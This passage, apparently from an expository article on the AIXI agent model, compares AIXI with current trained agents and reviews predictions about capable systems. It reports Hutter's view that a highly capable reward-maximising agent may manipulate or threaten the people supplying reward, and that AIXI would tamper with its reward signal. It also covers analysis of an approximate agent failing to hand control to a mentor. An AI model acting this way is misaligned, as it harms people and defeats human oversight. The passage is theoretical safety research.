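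Current agents also differ from AIXI in how they learn to act. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers usually train a network to predict, then use it only as a starting policy, which reinforcement learning adjusts according to past rewards. AIXI instead uses its predictions to look ahead. Meulemans and colleagues still see a likeness between their embedded agents and systems built on large pretrained networks, because both predict actions and percepts together. Those embedded agents are successors to AIXI, however, and the likeness does not extend to AIXItl. The comparisons include nothing in current systems that resembles AIXItl's search through all short policies or its proof that a value claim is valid.

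### Predicting how capable systems would behave

A theory of ideal agents might still predict what capable systems would do. Hutter predicts that a sufficiently intelligent agent may get more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide the reward. He adds that this is not specific to AIXI. The prediction follows from great ability and the goal of maximising reward, so it would apply to any other highly capable agent with that goal.

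Predictions that depend on AIXI itself are less secure. AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, so it would tamper with that signal if it expected the tampered signal to stay high for long enough. Hutter thinks it would probably not tamper when the signal serves its survival, because tampering would be unlikely to help it survive. What AIXI expects depends on its history and on the universal machine, and Leike's dogmatic prior shows that a suitable machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. AIXItl also depends on its axioms and bounds. It abandons the crop and has trouble with hashes because of how it selects policies, so these results are poor grounds for predicting how a system that works differently would behave.

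The analysis of approximation errors gives more specific predictions because it does not depend on the network's internal workings. One application is to Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and Cohen for a universal agent that makes pessimistic predictions and uses its own value estimates to decide when a mentor takes over. Any buildable agent would have to approximate those estimates, so it might keep control when the ideal agent would have given it up. Suwandi derives a cautious threshold at which the approximate agent never misses a handover that the ideal agent would make. This guarantee requires a known bound on the error in the current situation, and the bound loosens as the situation becomes rarer. In a situation that comes up once in a thousand runs, the allowance for error may have to be a thousand times larger. Suwandi also constructs a case in which the approximate agent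 makes the same handover decisions as the ideal one but still fails to avoid the event that the handovers were meant to prevent.
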